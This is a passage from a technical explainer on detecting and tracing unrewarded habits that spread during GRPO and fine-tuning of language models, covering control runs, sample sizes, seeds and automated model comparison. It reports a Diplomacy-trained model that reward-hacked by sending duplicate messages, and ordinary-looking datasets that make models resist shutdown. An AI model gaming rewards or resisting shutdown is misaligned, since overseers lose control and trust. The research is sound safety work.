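| KL penalty on training prompts | General drift in answers to those prompts | Mixed: less forgetting in one GRPO comparison, no consistent gain across model sizes |
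| KL penalty on prompts that should stay the same | Habits that spread to those prompts | Good in SFT; in GRPO it stopped the behaviour everywhere |
| On-policy sampling | Loss of earlier abilities | Good in comparison with SFT, but the cause is disputed; it did not stop habits from spreading |
| Lower learning rate | Loss of earlier abilities | Good in distillation, which is not reinforcement learning |
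| Protecting weights that earlier tasks changed | Loss of abilities from those tasks | Moderate: one study with three model sizes |
| Step-level or segment-level credit | Incidental wording in scored answers | Weak: clear mechanism, but tests measured accuracy |
| Loss masks | A token's own reward term | Good evidence from GRPO that masked tokens still change |
| Separately normalised rewards | Credit from one reward that reaches text meant for another | Weak: worked examples only |
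| Inoculation prompting | Unwanted traits under ordinary prompts | Good in SFT, partial in reinforcement learning; a request can bring the trait back |

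## How can an unrewarded change be detected and traced to its cause?

Many tests of these restraints measured only accuracy, which can stay the same while a habit spreads. Developers have to measure the habit itself to detect such a change. They also need comparison runs that each change one part of the original training setup to find the cause.

### A test in four steps

The test starts before training, with a written list of behaviours and a rule for counting each one. Any two models differ in something, so a difference picked out afterwards proves little. For example, *Is it RL or Data?* (Chaudhry, 2026) compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate its own correct answers. Chaudhry recorded the hypotheses, the predictions and the results that would refute them before the first training run. One prediction was that fine-tuning would recover most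 of GRPO's advantage if it used only prompts that the untrained model sometimes solved. Instead, it scored 2.7 points lower.

Next, developers measure each behaviour with and without the rewarded condition, before training and at several checkpoints. The user messages should be the same in both conditions, so that only the instruction differs. Developers can count words in sampled answers and also track a word's log-probability at fixed positions. Log-probabilities reveal smaller changes, like the animal preferences in Kim and Choi's student models, but this method misses the word at positions that weren't measured.

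The third step is to compare scores within groups. For each group that contains answers both with and without the feature, take

$$d=\text{mean reward with the feature}-\text{mean reward without it}$$

and average over groups. Pooling all answers can mislead. Suppose the policy gets 80 per cent of easy questions right and uses "let me see" in 60 per cent of those answers. On an equal number of hard questions, it is right 20 per cent of the time and uses the phrase 20 per cent of the time. If the phrase has no link to success on either kind, pooled answers that contain it are still right 65 per cent of the time, against 40 per cent for the rest. Within groups the average difference is zero, and GRPO compares answers only within groups. OpenAI's audit of creature words compared answers to the same task for this reason.

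A positive average means the reward tended to favour answers with the feature. If the average is close to zero but the feature still spreads, the cause is more likely to be coupling with other tokens, weighting by length, or training on other prompts.

Finally, developers retrain the model without the suspected reward and keep everything else the same. This is difficult in GRPO because removing a reward can also remove groups from the update. When all eight answers to a question are correct, only a small bonus for playfulness separates their scores, so without the bonus the group drops out. Shuffling the playfulness scores among the answers in each group avoids this, because it keeps the spread of the scores but makes them unrelated to the text. Masking the word in the loss does not replace this test, since updates on other tokens still change the word's probability.

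### What each comparison run rules out

| Comparison run | Explanation it can rule out |
|---|---|
| Random reward | The algorithm or chance updates produce the habit without any information from the scorer |
| Another reward, equal compute | Any training of this length on these prompts produces the habit |
| SFT on the same rollouts | Imitating the sampled texts is enough to produce the habit |
| Same settings, new random seeds | The habit is an accident of one run |

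Runs with a random reward, a different reward or SFT each test a different explanation for the habit. If the habit doesn't appear in one of these runs, that is evidence against the explanation the run tests. The habit is less likely to be an accident if it keeps appearing across repeated seeds. The SFT run is best done with rollouts saved from early in the GRPO run, because late rollouts already contain the habit, and a model that imitates them will pick it up whatever originally caused it.

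Chaudhry's runs allow a worked example with answer length, which earned no reward of its own. Every answer stopped at 4,352 tokens, and in the main runs an answer that hit this limit scored zero. All the trained models in the table used the same 100 counting problems:

| Training | Answers cut off, test problems | Answers cut off, harder problems |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.3% | 13.0% |
| GRPO, reward for correct answers | 8.7% | 47.5% |
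| GRPO, random reward | 4.7% | 7.5% |
| GRPO, reward for format only | 1.0% | 10.5% |
| Fine-tuning on correct answers | 2.0% | 12.2% |

The random reward didn't lengthen the answers, so GRPO's sampling and update rule probably weren't enough to do so by themselves. That run had only one seed, but in the runs with a correctness reward, at least 20 per cent of answers to the harder problems hit the length limit. The format and fine-tuning runs are weaker evidence because both discouraged long answers. Answers that hit the limit earned no format reward, and the fine-tuning data contained no such answers. The comparison suggests that the correctness reward caused the lengthening, but doesn't show how. Longer answers may have been right more often, or the averaging rule may have favoured them.

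It is also hard to equalize compute between runs when the behavior being studied is answer length. Each GRPO run took 300 steps and sampled 19,200 answers, but the runs that rewarded correctness trained on 23.0 million tokens each, while the random-reward run trained on 9.3 million.

The fine-tuning run also used different rollouts from GRPO. It drew 192 answers per prompt from the untrained model, while GRPO sampled new ones at every step. On a subset of the prompts, Chaudhry resampled three times during fine-tuning, which recovered about 30 per cent of GRPO's lead in accuracy. The rest could come from learning from failures, comparing answers within groups, resampling more often, a higher learning rate or more rollouts. The runs don't separate these possible causes.

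### How many responses a rare habit needs

Suppose a word appears in 1 of 1,000 responses before training and in 2 of 1,000 afterwards. With 1,000 responses from each model, the changed model would show no more mentions than the unchanged one in 39 per cent of comparisons. The usual approximation for the number needed from each model is

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_2-p_1)^2}$$

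where p₁ and p₂ are the two rates. The value 1.96 sets the chance of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real rise of this size (the power) at 80 per cent. With rates of 0.001 and 0.002, n is about 23,500 responses per model, which would contain around 24 mentions before training and 47 afterwards.

A rare habit is hardest to detect under prompts where training didn't reward it. In the invented goblin rates used earlier, training tripled mentions from 7.8 to 23.4 per 1,000 responses under the Nerdy prompt and from 0.1 to 0.3 elsewhere. Detecting the rise takes about 990 responses per model under the Nerdy prompt and about 78,500 elsewhere. A developer who collects 1,000 responses in each condition would probably find the habit under the Nerdy prompt, miss it elsewhere and wrongly conclude that it hadn't spread.

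The formula also assumes that responses are independent. If each prompt has ten responses and these have a correlation of 0.1 with one another, the required sample grows by a factor of 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9, from 23,500 responses to about 45,000. Using many prompts is therefore better than sampling the same ones repeatedly.

### How many training runs

All those responses can come from a single trained model, so they don't show how a second run would turn out. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026), three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model differed only in the random seed. Two averaged about 76 on the benchmarks and the third 68.7. The share of answers without the requested answer line ranged from 3 to 41 per cent, but the reasoning stayed in Greek in all three runs. One habit can be stable across seeds while another varies, and a developer can't tell which kind they have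 from a single pair of runs.

Seeds mattered much less in *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026), which repeated reinforcement learning on programming problems three times per setting. The standard deviation of accuracy was below 0.5 points for models with 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 to 1.0 for those with 7 billion. That training rewarded accuracy, though, and an unrewarded habit may vary more.

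Each setting needs roughly 15.7(σ/δ)² runs, where σ is the standard deviation between seeds and δ is the effect to detect. If σ is 5 points, detecting an effect of 5 points takes 16 runs, 3 points takes 44, and 2 points takes about 98. If σ is 1 point, about four runs are enough to detect an effect of 2 points. Few projects can do 98 runs per setting, so most can establish only large effects. Three seeds also give a poor estimate of σ. If results follow a normal distribution, the true value could plausibly be from half to six times the measured one.

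### Searching many words at once

Developers often don't know which word to count, so they compare the frequencies of thousands. At the 5 per cent significance level, testing 1,000 words whose frequencies haven't changed will still flag about 50 of them. Every extra prompt type or checkpoint adds more tests, and so more chances of a false positive.

The strictest common remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5 per cent threshold by the number of tests. For 1,000 words the threshold becomes 0.00005, and detecting the rise from 1 to 2 per 1,000 then takes about 72,000 responses per model instead of 23,500. The more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure sorts the p-values and compares the k-th smallest of m with 0.05k/m, so the twentieth smallest of 1,000 has to be below 0.001. This keeps the expected share of false alarms among the flagged words to 5 per cent, at least when the tests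 are independent.

Another approach is to search one set of responses for candidates and test only those on a fresh set. Testing five candidates, each at a threshold of 1 per cent, takes about 35,000 fresh responses per model. A word that a user happened to notice also needs fresh responses, because the ones in which the user noticed it can't be used to test it.

These corrections deal only with sampling noise. Two runs with the same reward but different seeds can have real differences in many words, so a developer should also apply the same search to such a pair and count the words it flags.

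### Comparing models without a list of behaviours

Word counts miss changes in tone, attitude or strategy. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (Pope, Thibodeau and colleagues, 2026) uses language models to look for any difference between two versions of a model. Both versions answer the same prompts, sorted into groups by topic. For each group, one language model reads about 20 pairs of answers and describes a possible difference. Another then scores how well each answer to a new set of prompts fits that description, without being told which version wrote it. The method keeps the proposed difference only if these scores separate the two versions after a Benjamini–Hochberg correction.

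To check the method, Pope and colleagues planted 36 personas through hidden instructions, and it recovered the persona in all four runs for each. They then examined three real changes. A Llama model with ten edited facts often drifted into Albanian and Soviet politics, which fits the edits, since one concerned Albania's capital. A test based on yes-or-no answers had shown almost no change. The method's findings depend on the prompts. For a model made to forget Harry Potter, none of 135 proposed differences survived on questions about personality, but about 10 of 50 did on prompts that asked for factual completions.

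None of those changes came from group-relative training, but the method needs only outputs, so it could also compare a GRPO run with a control run. It would usually miss a rare verbal tic, because a habit found in 2 of 1,000 responses has only a 4 per cent chance of appearing in a sample of 20, and the model that proposes differences can work only from the sampled answers.

In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched a GRPO run in which they trained a 235-billion-parameter Qwen model to play Diplomacy, a board game of alliances and betrayal. They ran the transcripts through a separate model and used a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits a model's internal activity into many small features, to identify which features were active. They then looked for features that became more or less common during training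 and grouped similar ones.

Researchers tested each finding by asking language models which of two excerpts came from later in training, with and without a description of the finding. The descriptions significantly improved accuracy for 26 of 29 grouped features, compared with 3 of 14 descriptions that a language model had written from summaries of the games. The test was fairly easy because one excerpt came from a passage that showed the feature. The descriptions helped people less consistently, and one about switching to foreign languages lowered their accuracy by 28 points.

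The search also led to an apparent case of spillover. The reward included 0.02 points for each message sent during certain phases, and the model learned to send duplicates. It also began to write duplicate diary entries, which earned no reward. Yan and colleagues interpret this as reward hacking that spread to a similar action, but they report only that both kinds of duplication increased together. Another possible explanation is that games with many duplicate messages also contained more duplicate diary entries, which were then reinforced by the same higher advantage. Comparing games from the same group with equal numbers of messages would test this, and a run without the message reward would test it more directly.

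Two other methods trace a habit back to training texts. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026) describes one tool that finds unintended behaviours in released models and another that matches them with patterns in the training data of Tülu 3, an open model. *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) compares the internal activity of OLMo 2 before and after preference training, groups the changes and looks for the examples responsible. In GRPO, the equivalent of a training example is a rollout with its advantage, so developers need to save both to trace a habit this way.

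### Predicting side effects before training

Predicting a habit would take less work than finding it afterwards. In *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), at the research organisation Transluce and the University of California, Berkeley, built a large test of such prediction. They searched automatically for fine-tuning datasets that look ordinary but bring out one of eight behaviours, such as resisting shutdown, encouraging drunk driving or answering as if from the nineteenth century. They found 6,575 datasets, most with about 150 examples. One consists of everyday questions, yet a model trained on it responds to criticism with repetitive apologies.

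In a study with 64 of these datasets, 21 machine-learning researchers read examples and guessed which of the eight behaviours each dataset would produce. Their guesses were correct in 63 per cent of cases. Random guessing would have scored 50 per cent, because most datasets produce several of the eight. The best language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 86 per cent. The researchers identified the specific behaviour that the search had aimed for in 21 per cent of cases and the model did so in 57 per cent, compared with 12.5 per cent by chance.

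The stricter figures better measure insight into a particular dataset. About 67 per cent of the datasets in the study made models resist shutdown more often, so someone who always gave that answer would have beaten the researchers. GPT-5.6 Sol usually gave the same answer when it missed the intended behaviour.

Ye and colleagues found all the datasets by fine-tuning one small model, Qwen3-1.7B. When they tried five other models, 72 per cent of the datasets had the same effect on all five. Among the datasets that were hardest for language models to predict, 53 per cent did. Some effects disappeared when they repeated the training on the same data, which is another reason to use several seeds.

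All these effects came from supervised fine-tuning, where anyone can read the training texts in advance. In GRPO the policy writes the texts during training, so predicting the effects would require the prompts, the scorer and a sample of scored rollouts from the starting model. Before the first update, comparing the rollouts within each group can show which features the reward would favour, but not how far those features would spread to other prompts.
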